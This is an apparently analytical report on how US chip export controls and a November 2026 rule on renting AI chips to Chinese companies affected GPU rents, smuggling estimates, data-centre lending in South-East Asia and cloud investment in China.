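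Smuggling can pull Chinese rents down towards the world level, but it cannot by itself explain rents 40% below it, because smugglers have to pay the world price for a chip and also cover their risk. Some A100s had entered China lawfully before the controls of October 2022, and owners with idle ones had reason to rent them out cheaply. Chinese demand was also far lower than it became in 2026. The sample covers only four small companies and one ageing chip, but it suggests that nearly two years of controls had not made the A100 expensive to rent in China.

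### The shortage of spring 2026

By early 2026 Chinese AI companies could not serve all their customers, and Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes how they responded. In January the developer Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level. It raised prices in February and March and refunded some subscribers on 13 April. Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package in April and kept only a premium one, which often sold out. Tencent Cloud, Baidu and ByteDance set periodic quotas on heavy use. DeepSeek's service went down for almost twelve hours in late March.

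The companies also rationed their own use of chips. Over the Spring Festival holiday, Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work across departments to free chips for its models, and ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant.

Rental prices understate how scarce chips were, because much of the shortage did not show up in them. A company that sells flat-fee subscriptions and competes for users may set quotas rather than raise prices, and price indexes don't record the customers it turns away.

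Caixin attributes this to demand outpacing chip supply. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, use tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task than chatbots do. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and providers bill by the token. In April, weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models, was seven to eight times its level a year earlier, and Chinese models accounted for much of the growth.

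American companies were short of chips as well. On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers to its coding tool use it through third-party agents, because heavy use through those agents made the flat fee unprofitable. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys cloud companies and their customers about rents, compares finding a cluster to rent with "trying to buy drugs" in *The Great GPU Shortage*. GMT8 Press reports that the firm's price for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when the industry had almost nothing left to rent. Rationing in China is therefore, on its own, weak evidence for the effect of the controls. The Chinese measures look harsher, since Zhipu cut its sales by four-fifths and Alibaba Cloud withdrew its basic package, but nobody has measured the difference.

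### Rents in summer and autumn

Prices for the Chinese market were not published regularly until 3 July 2026, when Shanghai Metals Market, a company that reports metal prices, started a daily index of chip rental prices. *Launch of SMM GPU Cloud Compute Spot Price Index* (2026) explains that the company collects deals and public listings, adjusts them to a common specification and takes points from the resulting spread of prices. It also warns that actual deals may fall outside the published range. The monthly prices used here are for a whole server of eight chips and include the chips' own electricity.

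An eight-chip server at 82,500 yuan a month costs 14.32 yuan per GPU-hour, based on 5,760 GPU-hours in a 720-hour month. That is $2.14 at about 6.68 yuan to the dollar, the mid-November rate used throughout the table.

| Nvidia chip | Place and date (2026) | Yuan per server-month | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | One deal for 128 servers, 16 October | 127,000 | 3.30 |
| H100 | Yangtze River Delta, 19 October | 82,500 | 2.14 |
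| H800 | Beijing area, 24 September | 71,250 | 1.85 |
| H20 (96 GB) | Beijing area, 8 October | 42,500 | 1.10 |
| A100 | Yangtze River Delta, 9 October | 39,000 | 1.01 |
| A800 | Yangtze River Delta, 24 September | 35,000 | 0.91 |

The figures are index averages except the H200 figure, which comes from a confirmed lease reported by Shanghai Metals Market and includes 6% value-added tax.

Rents for H100 servers rose quickly over the summer and then levelled off. On 20 July a customer seeking a short lease had a budget of about 71,000 yuan a month per server. In August a data centre in Zhejiang province offered one for 76,000 on a one-year lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month*. By 21 September the top of the Yangtze range had reached 87,000, and a customer whose needs Shanghai Metals Market treats as comparable to those of the July customer had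 a budget of 90,000, or 27% more. The average then stayed at 82,500 until at least 19 October, although a buyer in Beijing had bid 88,000 a week earlier. The July and August figures are single offers, so the size of the summer rise is uncertain.

Rents for the A100 also rose slightly. The Yangtze average went from 37,500 yuan in late September to 39,000 on 9 October, as tenants took the cheapest servers first. At $1.01 per GPU-hour, the chip rented for about a third more than small Chinese clouds had charged two years earlier, in 2024. The contracts are not identical, but hardware normally loses value as it ages.

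Rents for the H800, a compliant chip with slower links than the H100, fell instead. A one-year lease in central China dropped 9%, from 76,000 yuan in August to 69,000 in September. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* attributes the drop to customers moving to faster chips. H20 rents also fell slightly in October. Customers were bidding up rents for some Nvidia chips but not others, which a general shortage of computing power would not explain by itself.

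H200 prices are harder to follow because the terms vary so much. A quote of 140,000 yuan in August, a buyer's budget of 134,000 in September and the October deal at 127,000 suggest a decline, but on 9 October the owner of 64 servers in north-west China was asking 132,000 on a five-year lease, the first time such a contract had passed 130,000. Prices also depend on the version of the chip. Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* reports that H200s that plug in as ordinary expansion cards rented for 98,000 on five-year terms, while those in modules with faster links between the chips rented for 120,000 to 143,000.

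In early September a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per server for a three-month H100 lease, 18% above the top of the usual range, but no owner accepted. Owners prefer long leases, which may explain this case. Still, when the best offer goes unfilled, something other than price is partly determining who gets servers.

One possible explanation is paperwork. In October, according to Shanghai Metals Market, a leading Chinese cloud company adding inference capacity would accept only servers with a customs declaration and proof of ownership, and insisted on signing directly with the owner. A server without those papers has fewer possible tenants and should rent for less. If so, the index averages rents from two markets, much like the lawful and unlawful markets of 2024.

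### Buying the newest chips

The index leaves out Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In October a B300 "rack" sold for $2.8 million in China, 4.7 times the price of about $600,000 elsewhere, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. "Rack" here probably means an eight-chip server, which would put the price per chip at $350,000 in China and $75,000 elsewhere. A full Nvidia rack has 72 chips, so at $600,000 each chip would sell for about $8,300, less than the $11,400 that large Chinese companies are paying for a much weaker compliant card.

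Price quotes from September support the Chinese figure. Shanghai Metals Market listed servers in Shenzhen, which it called only "high-end computing power", at 13.9 million to 16.9 million yuan ($2.1 million to $2.5 million) each. They were very likely Blackwell servers, because they cost more than twice as much as an H200 server. Similar servers cost $1.1 million to $1.55 million in Hong Kong. The price gap therefore has at least two parts, one between the wider world and Hong Kong, which the US controls also cover, and another between Hong Kong and the mainland.

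For the H200, the price difference between Hong Kong and the mainland can be measured separately. In the week to 24 September, an eight-chip server with the faster links cost about 6 million yuan ($898,000) in Shenzhen, 20% to 30% more than the $693,000 to $750,000 that sellers asked in Hong Kong. The cheapest Hong Kong lot came with a condition that the servers not enter the mainland. The United States already licenses H200 sales case by case, while Beijing has held back approval for large imports, and about 600,000 of the chips are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Chinese policy is therefore a more likely cause of the price gap than American policy, and tax may account for some of it.

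The B300 price needs more explanation, because Chinese companies could still lawfully rent the same chip abroad in October. If a buyer pays $2.8 million for an eight-chip server and runs it nonstop for five years, the hardware costs about $7.99 per GPU-hour, before electricity or interest. Renting a B300 outside China cost $7.72 per hour at the end of October on the Liquid Compute index, so anyone willing to use a foreign data centre would have rented.

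Buyers who paid $2.8 million presumably could not rent or did not want to. Some may have held data that Chinese rules keep in the country. Others may have expected to lose access, or had already run into Nvidia's limit on its cloud partners' Chinese business. The price they paid is evidence about the effect of the ban on selling chips to China, which began long before the November rule. The rule should raise the price further by pushing former renters into the same small market.

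Chinese companies that rented abroad could face higher upfront payments. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had been discussing clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. One source told CNBC about a proposal that Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. Nobody has reported whether Moonshot agreed.

A larger advance payment does not in itself raise the rent. For example, if a contract were worth $100 million and other customers paid $25 million in advance, Moonshot would pay $32.5 million to $37.5 million in advance. At 10% interest, paying the extra a year early would cost it $0.75 million to $1.25 million, about 1% of the contract. The danger is that Moonshot might not get the advance back if its access were cut off. Cloud companies and their lenders were already allowing for a possible ban, and the proposal would have moved part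 of that risk to the customer.

### Readings after 16 November

Few Chinese prices have appeared since BIS released the rule. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) puts the composite index at 16.535 yuan (about $2.48) per GPU-hour on 20 November, the day after the rule took effect. This figure can't be validly compared with October's average for the H100, which it exceeds by 15%, because the index converts H100s, A100s, H20s, gaming cards and Huawei chips into H100-equivalents and blends them. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index* (2026) says the result is not the price of any one chip.

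Single-chip prices barely moved. On 19 November the A100 price in the Pearl River Delta was 0.02% below the previous assessment, according to Shanghai Metals Market. The A800 price in the Yangtze delta had risen by 0.01% on 16 November. Both prices are in dollars, so changes this small probably come from the exchange rate.

There was little reason to expect a larger effect on prices so soon, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and most of their customers can presumably keep using them until then. Rents for older chips are also a poor early indicator, because a company that loses a Blackwell cluster in Johor will want Blackwells or H200s before it wants A100s. No regular public index covers Blackwell rents in China.

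### Higher rents everywhere

AI chip rents rose in China in 2026, as they did almost everywhere. On Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November, Colette Kress, its finance chief and then interim chief executive, said that customers renewing multi-year leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, were paying up to twice the original price. B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch. Kress linked this to a fall of nearly 60% in token prices since May, which had encouraged people to use more tokens, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Nvidia benefits when its old chips look valuable, and "up to twice" describes the highest renewal prices, not the typical ones. However, independent figures from the investment firm a16z also show large increases. H200 rents rose 143% and B200 rents 111% between the start of 2026 and October, according to 华商网's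 *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026).

World rents rose unevenly. According to a16z, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter and recovered in April and May, whereas the SemiAnalysis series for one-year H100 contracts rose over the winter. The two probably track different kinds of lease. In November, contract rents for the B300 and its close relative the GB300 fell by 10%, the first monthly drop for many contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. The B200's short-term rent that month was still 28% above its May level, according to figures from the price-data firm Silicon Data cited in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

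The H100 allows the best comparison because prices are available for both markets in the same week. In mid-October, an index of neocloud transactions was $2.74 per GPU-hour, and the median advertised price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). The Chinese average of $2.14 was 22% below the transaction index and 39% below the median advertised price. Even the unsuccessful September bid of 100,000 yuan a month for a server works out to only $2.60 per GPU-hour.

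The Chinese and foreign prices are not perfectly comparable, because the Chinese one is for a bare server leased for at least a month, whereas the foreign ones may include shorter rentals and extra services. But the gap is wide enough that the yuan would have to strengthen to about 5.2 to the dollar to close it. Chinese customers who rented an H100 in China in October paid no visible premium over foreign prices. Chinese companies had been renting large numbers of chips abroad, which pushed up the foreign price, so Chinese demand may explain part of the gap.

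A lower price in China can persist because the barrier between the Chinese and foreign markets also deters foreign customers. A German company could in principle rent an H100 in Shanghai at the Chinese price, but few foreign companies would want to send data there or depend on a chip that they cannot verify was legally imported. Chinese H100 owners therefore compete for Chinese customers, who can also choose lawful chips such as the H20 or domestic ones.

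In these figures, only newer hardware costs more in mainland China than outside it. Mainland buyers paid 20% to 30% more than the Hong Kong price for an H200 server, a gap that Beijing probably caused, and several times the foreign price for a B300. Earlier, the H100's black-market price peaked and then fell as chips arrived. Blackwell prices might follow the same course, though the November rule requires licences for shipments to South-East Asia in order to stop that supply.

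### How many chips arrive illegally

Estimates of illegal chip imports vary widely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China. ChinaTalk's April estimate was lower, at 452,000. Epoch AI also found that China's customs records for 2024 and 2025 show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the 2024 Chinese price for an H100, the difference of about $3 billion would buy roughly 100,000 to 130,000 chips, or 15–20% of the median estimate.

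These chips must have kept Chinese prices down. As a rough estimate, if the elasticity of demand is one, meaning buyers spend the same total whatever the price, losing a third of the supply would raise the price by half. At the low end of Epoch AI's range the rise would be about a fifth, and at the high end the price would more than double. The real effect would have been smaller, because before November companies short of chips at home could have rented more abroad.

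Illegal trade should do much less to hold down Blackwell prices. A B300 server sells for about $2.2 million more in China than abroad, and if sellers could bring in many more at that margin, the Chinese price would already have fallen. Smugglers do get some of the newest hardware through. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported on 28 November that a company had installed a GB300 rack in a Shanghai data centre and pledged it as collateral for a 96 million yuan bank loan.

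US officials believe the illegal trade is worth billions of dollars, but they don't say how they value it or which chips it involves. If it were worth $3 billion and consisted entirely of B300 servers at the foreign price of $600,000 each, it would involve 5,000 servers, or 40,000 chips. Those chips would be equivalent to about 136,000 H100s, a little over a tenth of what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies were renting abroad when the rule took effect.

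## Prices and finance in the countries that host the data centres

When Chinese customers lose access, the price of renting chips should fall wherever providers have spare ones. Most of those providers should be in South-East Asia, which has about two-thirds of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The owners of the data centres and chips there rely heavily on borrowed money, and their lenders reacted to the November rule within days.

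### Why the chips went to South-East Asia

Singapore leads the region in data centres, but it is short of land, and its government rations new building. A round of applications that closed in March 2026 offered 200 megawatts of new capacity, about a fifth of what the country already had, according to The Nation's *ASEAN races to attract data-centre investment as spending nears US$30bn*. Much of the demand that Singapore could not meet went to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, where land and electricity are cheap. By 2025 Malaysia had more than two-thirds of the capacity under construction in the region's five main growth markets, according to the consultancy DC Byte, cited in Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth*.

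Chinese operators had a reason to move into the host countries before the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. In 2021 Beijing published a three-year plan that urged its data-centre companies to expand abroad, especially in countries such as Malaysia that had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme. The controls added a stronger reason, because data-centre owners in the host countries could buy Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could not. Chinese developers mostly leased data centres from non-Chinese owners. They trained more of their models offshore after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*.

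The host countries now have a lot at stake. Malaysia approved data centre and cloud computing projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of all the investment it approved in that period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.

### How such a data centre is paid for

Several businesses often share one site. A landlord such as DayOne or Bridge provides the building, power and cooling. A neocloud such as Aolani buys the chips and installs them there, and an AI company such as ByteDance rents time on them. The industry calls this co-location. According to The Business Times, the French bank Natixis estimates that 84% of data centres in South-East Asia are co-location sites and that companies built the other 16% for their own use, compared with 48% in the United States.

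The landlord typically borrows against a long contract with a large "anchor" tenant, as Mondaq's *Data Center Projects In Asia* describes for the biggest sites. The neocloud borrows to buy chips. Its lenders rely on the customer's contract for repayment and sometimes take the chips as collateral, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*. If one Chinese company is the main customer, repayment of both loans depends on that company.

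Natixis counts $48 billion of syndicated loans, which several lenders share, for data centres in the region since 2023. South-East Asian banks supplied 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%, and Natixis could not identify the other lenders. Fifteen Chinese banks also pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance for data centres there. The $48 billion must exclude this loan, because the Chinese banks' 12% share comes to only $5.8 billion.

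These borrowers need to keep most of their data centre capacity rented out. Natixis cites a cost model by American Compute, a data-centre firm, in which a B200 cluster funded mostly by debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. In April 2025 the trade paper DigiTimes put the threshold for AI data centres inside China at 70% to 75%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*.

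A cluster that must be 80% full to break even has costs of $80 for every $100 it earns when full. If rents fall by 7% and every chip stays busy, profit drops from $20 to $13. If rents hold but a tenant using 45% of the cluster leaves, the owner takes in $55 and loses $25. The owner would do better to refill the space at a deep discount, but if the average rent across the cluster falls by more than 20%, the cluster loses money even when full.

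Some lenders were cautious before the November rule. Crédit Agricole had reached its own cap on data-centre lending by July and was trying to sell part of a Hong Kong loan, according to The Business Times' *Hong Kong data centre loan sale shows banks limiting sector exposure*. In the autumn, lenders began to ask for termination fees, larger upfront payments and early repayment when financing chips meant for Chinese customers. GMI Cloud, a neocloud, was seeking $300 million for chips in Thailand that Tencent would use. Under one proposed term, it would have to repay everything early if the United States put Tencent on a list of restricted parties. The November rule restricts Tencent without listing it, so the rule alone would not trigger that term.

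### How much capacity depends on Chinese customers

The most widely quoted estimate, published by Natixis on 23 November, is that 32% of the data-centre capacity now operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, based on known owners and tenants. The share would be at most 63%, if every unknown tenant were Chinese. The gap shows how little the public knows about who rents these buildings. The share is above 45% in both Malaysia and Thailand, and about 15% in Singapore.

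The estimate covers all data-centre capacity, including data centres that run shopping sites or social media on ordinary processors. It also counts capacity whose owners have Chinese links, whoever the tenants are. Natixis concedes that what counts as a Chinese link is unclear. It includes Bridge, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital, mainly because of Bridge's customers. The share of AI chips that Chinese companies use could therefore be higher or lower than 32%.

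Other estimates for Malaysia are similar but no more precise. Analysts estimate that 30% to 45% of its capacity serves Chinese demand, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*. American companies account for about 30% of the 8.4 gigawatts in Malaysia's data-centre power contracts, but it is less clear who the other users are, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*.

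Almost any site with a large Chinese tenant needs a licence under the November rule. Clifford Kurz, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, calculates that the rule's threshold corresponds to about one megawatt of contracted power. Kurz told reporters on 25 November that some operators will have to look for new customers, according to Toyo Keizai.

### Loans after 16 November

By early December, reporters had identified five large loans in difficulty:

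| Borrower and site | Amount | Chinese customer | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some delayed a decision |
| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | None named | Stopped bringing in further lenders |
| Aolani, Malaysia | $480 million | ByteDance | Stopped work on the loan |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined |
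| GMI Cloud, Thailand | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

Bloomberg is the source for every row of the table except Zankore's. Other newspapers reprinted its stories, including The Straits Times as *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* and NDTV as *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, so the number of articles is a poor guide to how many people confirmed the facts. The accounts come from unnamed bankers and others close to the talks. Natixis's example of a frozen loan is also Aolani's.

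The evidence is strongest for Aolani. According to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*, bankers at five lenders told Bloomberg that they had discussed pulling out of the loan or not joining it, and some called it dead. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its financing partners to deliver the project in compliance with the rule. The Financial Times separately reported that some bankers had stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million and that ByteDance might drop the deal.

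Reuters reported that Zankore, a neocloud that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat is developing with Nokia and Nvidia, signed its loan in September but has not drawn any of it. Its lenders are asking whether the chips can lawfully go to Indonesia, according to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*. Natixis, the bank behind the exposure estimates, is one of those lenders, so it has money at risk itself.

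The five loans come to about $10.9 billion. Borrowers in Asia-Pacific raised a record $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, according to the data company Dealogic. Lenders agreed nearly all of that before the rule, so the record doesn't show that they are unconcerned by it. Bloomberg's count is lower, at about $49 billion for the region since 2023, which is less than Dealogic's figures imply for the past two years alone.

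More lenders are now questioning data-centre clients than refusing to lend to them. NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips* reports that Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three big banks have asked these clients who uses their chips. OCBC, one of the Singapore banks, said that the vast majority of its data-centre lending was to large American cloud companies and that it did not expect material concerns. Data centres account for a low single-digit percentage of the three Singapore banks' loans, so the danger is greater for new projects than for the banks. A lawyer at Reed Smith expects lenders to demand a US licence before they release money for chips.

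S&P's analysts wrote on 24 November that lenders would probably stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule the next day. Every cancelled loan means fewer chips to rent in 2027 and 2028, which would eventually push rental prices outside China back up.

### Halted shipments and chips for resale

In the last week of November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Partners such as Dell and Supermicro then told buyers their orders would not ship, according to three unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The three did not know whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment. Singapore's deputy prime minister said on 27 November that his government had not confirmed the halt. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *Data centre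 giants in Singapore play down double whammy* expect the halt to be brief.

A halt in shipments of new chips to the host countries should support rents there. If Nvidia sends the same servers to Texas or Norway instead, supply will grow in those places, and rents could fall in countries that never had Chinese tenants.

CNBC reported on 25 November that owners were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia processors for resale, including thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart and the only named source, said that the increase was a direct result of the rule and that one seller had given the rule as the reason. Two others said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*).

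CNBC gave no exact number. If there were 5,000 chips, they would have the computing power of about 17,000 H100s, or 1.4% of what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad. Most owners had not put their chips up for sale by late November, which is to be expected because existing arrangements can run until 17 February 2027.

### Did the rule lower rents?

The most often quoted price for computing power in the host countries comes from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for computing power and tracks more than 200 data-centre companies. On its index, a B300 cost $4.55 per GPU-hour in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 on 24 November. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that neoclouds in Asia-Pacific that had been selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies were trying to sell their excess capacity to American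 buyers. Jain would not name the sellers or the buyers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

The 7% fall fits the theory, but some of it may have come before the rule. Jain also said that the price had been dropping over the course of October, and 16 of the 24 days between the last two readings came before BIS released the rule. The published figures do not show how much of the 53-cent fall came afterwards. Rents for the H200, unlike those for the B300, were still rising in October, according to figures from Ornn, another price-data firm, reported in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). On 1 October the neocloud Nebius had raised its B300 list price from $7.85 to $9.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

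Rents also move this much without any new rule. Ornn's spot price for a B200 fell by 31% in three weeks in June, as finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026) reported at the time. The falls that other firms recorded in November were much smaller:

| Price series | Chip | Period in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn, spot | B200 | 30 May to 21 June | −31% |
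| Liquid Compute index | B300 | End of October to 24 November | −7% |
| Ornn, on demand | B200 | 8 to 24 November | −8.8% |
| SemiAnalysis, contracts | B300 and GB300 | October to November | −10% |

NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays Ornn's November figure from a report by The Information. The period it covers also starts eight days before the announcement. In the same report, an executive at an AI company said that multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in recent weeks. Another had just signed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. By contrast, UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？* cites a TechCrunch report of 3 December that SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all saw rents as relatively stable. A few private deals can be far from the average, which may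 explain the difference.

Several causes had nothing to do with China. SpaceX, which rents out its spare chips, cut its Blackwell rates for smaller customers from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It also sought a new customer for about 50,000 H200s because Anthropic did not plan to renew its lease, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Those H200s have roughly three times the computing power of 5,000 B300s. Some AI companies were reselling capacity they had over-ordered, and total spending on AI had stopped growing by some measures. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that investors had been selling shares in neoclouds since October.

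Even so, a fall that began before the rule could be partly an effect of compute denial. Nvidia had told cloud companies in the summer to limit new Chinese business, and Oracle cancelled its Tencent lease in early November. Providers with new B300s may have lost their expected tenants weeks before BIS acted.

The bank DBS estimates that the four host countries and Brazil have 7% to 9% of the world's operating data-centre capacity. In Natixis's base case, Chinese tenants hold a third of that, or 2% to 3% of the world total. If they gave up all of it and the elasticity of demand were one, world rents would fall by roughly 2% to 3%, but they have so far given up little. The measured falls are larger, at 7% to 10%. However, general data-centre capacity is a poor proxy for AI chips, and much of the world's AI capacity is never rented out, so displaced chips could lower rents more than this estimate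 suggests.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in December that rents were rising for large blocks of chips with fast links and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000, IBTimes UK reports. Chinese companies mostly rented large clusters abroad, so their departure should lower the price of large blocks first. Musk's account is therefore evidence against the rule as the cause of the falling rents, but it is weak evidence because he gave no figures and has chips to rent out.

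Later rental prices could settle the question if someone published them by location. If a B300 on a one-year lease became cheaper in Johor than in Virginia, the likely explanation would be the loss of Chinese tenants, since weak demand everywhere would lower both prices. The gap would probably stay small because American customers can rent in Johor too, but it should widen after 17 February if BIS refuses most licences. Natixis suggests watching licence approvals, cancelled leases, Malaysia's server imports and whether American cloud companies take over the space. Server imports will be hard to interpret while Nvidia's halt lasts, because the halt would reduce them even if demand did not fall.

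### Who loses, who gains and what the hosts plan

If denying access caused the whole 53-cent fall in the hourly price, a customer renting 1,000 B300s all year would save about $4.6 million. The provider would lose the same amount, provided its chips stayed rented. Empty data halls lose money without benefiting any renter. The savings are also spread over customers around the world, while the costs fall on a few operators and their lenders.

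Neoclouds will probably lose money first, because they own the chips and owe the money for them. The rating agency Fitch expects those with Chinese customers to offer their capacity to others at a discount or to sell less advanced computing. Long contracts for space and power protect landlords at first, but a neocloud in financial trouble may stop paying rent, according to The Free Press Journal's *US AI Chip Curbs Cloud Asia-Pacific Data Centre Boom*. Share and property prices may react sooner than rents. DayOne has put its US listing on hold, and a consortium including BlackRock is considering a lower offer for a group of Asia-Pacific data centres, according to Bloomberg's sources.

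Most hosts look to American cloud companies as replacement tenants. These companies need no licence to bring chips into the four countries, and opposition to new data centres at home gives them a reason to build abroad. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect little harm to the country's builders, whose clients are mostly Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. Digital Realty, an American landlord, has more applicants than space for a 50-megawatt site in Singapore and may favour those that can import chips easily.

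Replacing Chinese tenants will be harder for a neocloud in Johor than for a landlord in Singapore. Tom's Hardware reports that one Singapore-based group told the Financial Times it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". Andrew Kitson of the research firm BMI doubts that local demand can fill the gap quickly, and expects even the large American companies to invest more slowly for 12 to 18 months. New projects may move to countries where chip deliveries do not need the new licences. UDN's *失去免死金牌？* cites consultants who name Vietnam as a rising alternative, although the limit on renting to Chinese companies applies there too.

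Hosts could install Chinese accelerators and keep their Chinese tenants, since the limit on rentals covers only chips under US control, but there is little evidence that they will. In September Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a state AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle. However, the plan predates the rule, and its aim was greater national control over data. Commercial hosts would have less reason to choose Huawei, because Chinese companies came to Johor for Nvidia chips and can rent Huawei's at home.

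## Cloud investment inside China

A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Johor can replace them at home only if it can get chips there. Denying Chinese companies access to advanced chips gives them a reason to build more data centres but makes those data centres harder to fill. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 but has limited the renting of them only since November 2026. Nearly all the evidence about investment therefore comes from years when Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad.

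### How much the largest companies spend

Much of the investment comes from four internet companies: Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. Their capital spending, which covers chips, buildings and other long-lasting assets, was about $35 billion in 2024 and more than $50 billion in 2025. It should reach about $100 billion in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis estimates relayed in UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts, but ByteDance is private, so its figures come from newspapers quoting unnamed people.

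| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | About 120 billion yuan (year to September, AI and cloud only) | 145 billion yuan (January to September, all spending) |
| Tencent | About 79 billion yuan | 166 billion yuan (January to September) |
| ByteDance | 150 billion yuan (reported) | 160 billion to 470 billion yuan (successive reported plans) |
| These three and Baidu | Over $50 billion | About $100 billion |
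| Largest US cloud companies | Over $300 billion | Up to $725 billion |

In early 2025 Alibaba pledged to spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). It had therefore averaged under 38 billion yuan a year before the pledge. Alibaba reported spending about 120 billion in the four quarters to September 2025. Its capital expenditure was 67.8 billion in the June quarter of 2026, up 75% on a year earlier (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%*), and 50.5 billion in the September quarter, up 60%.

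Tencent's spending rose more steeply. It spent 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and another 81.4 billion in the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026).

ByteDance's reported capital spending plans for 2026 have grown repeatedly. The first was for 160 billion yuan, up from 150 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stocktwits' *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals* (2025). In May, Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) reported an increase to at least 200 billion. Bloomberg's sources later said the company was considering spending as much as $70 billion, or about 470 billion yuan. Bloomberg called that more than double the 2025 total, but it is more than three times the Financial Times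 figure for 2025, so the two probably count different things.

The SemiAnalysis total fits ByteDance's smaller spending plan. If Alibaba and Tencent spend as much in the fourth quarter as they did in the third, Alibaba will spend about 196 billion yuan for the year and Tencent about 248 billion. The three companies' total would then be about $96 billion if ByteDance spends 200 billion yuan, or $136 billion if it spends $70 billion.

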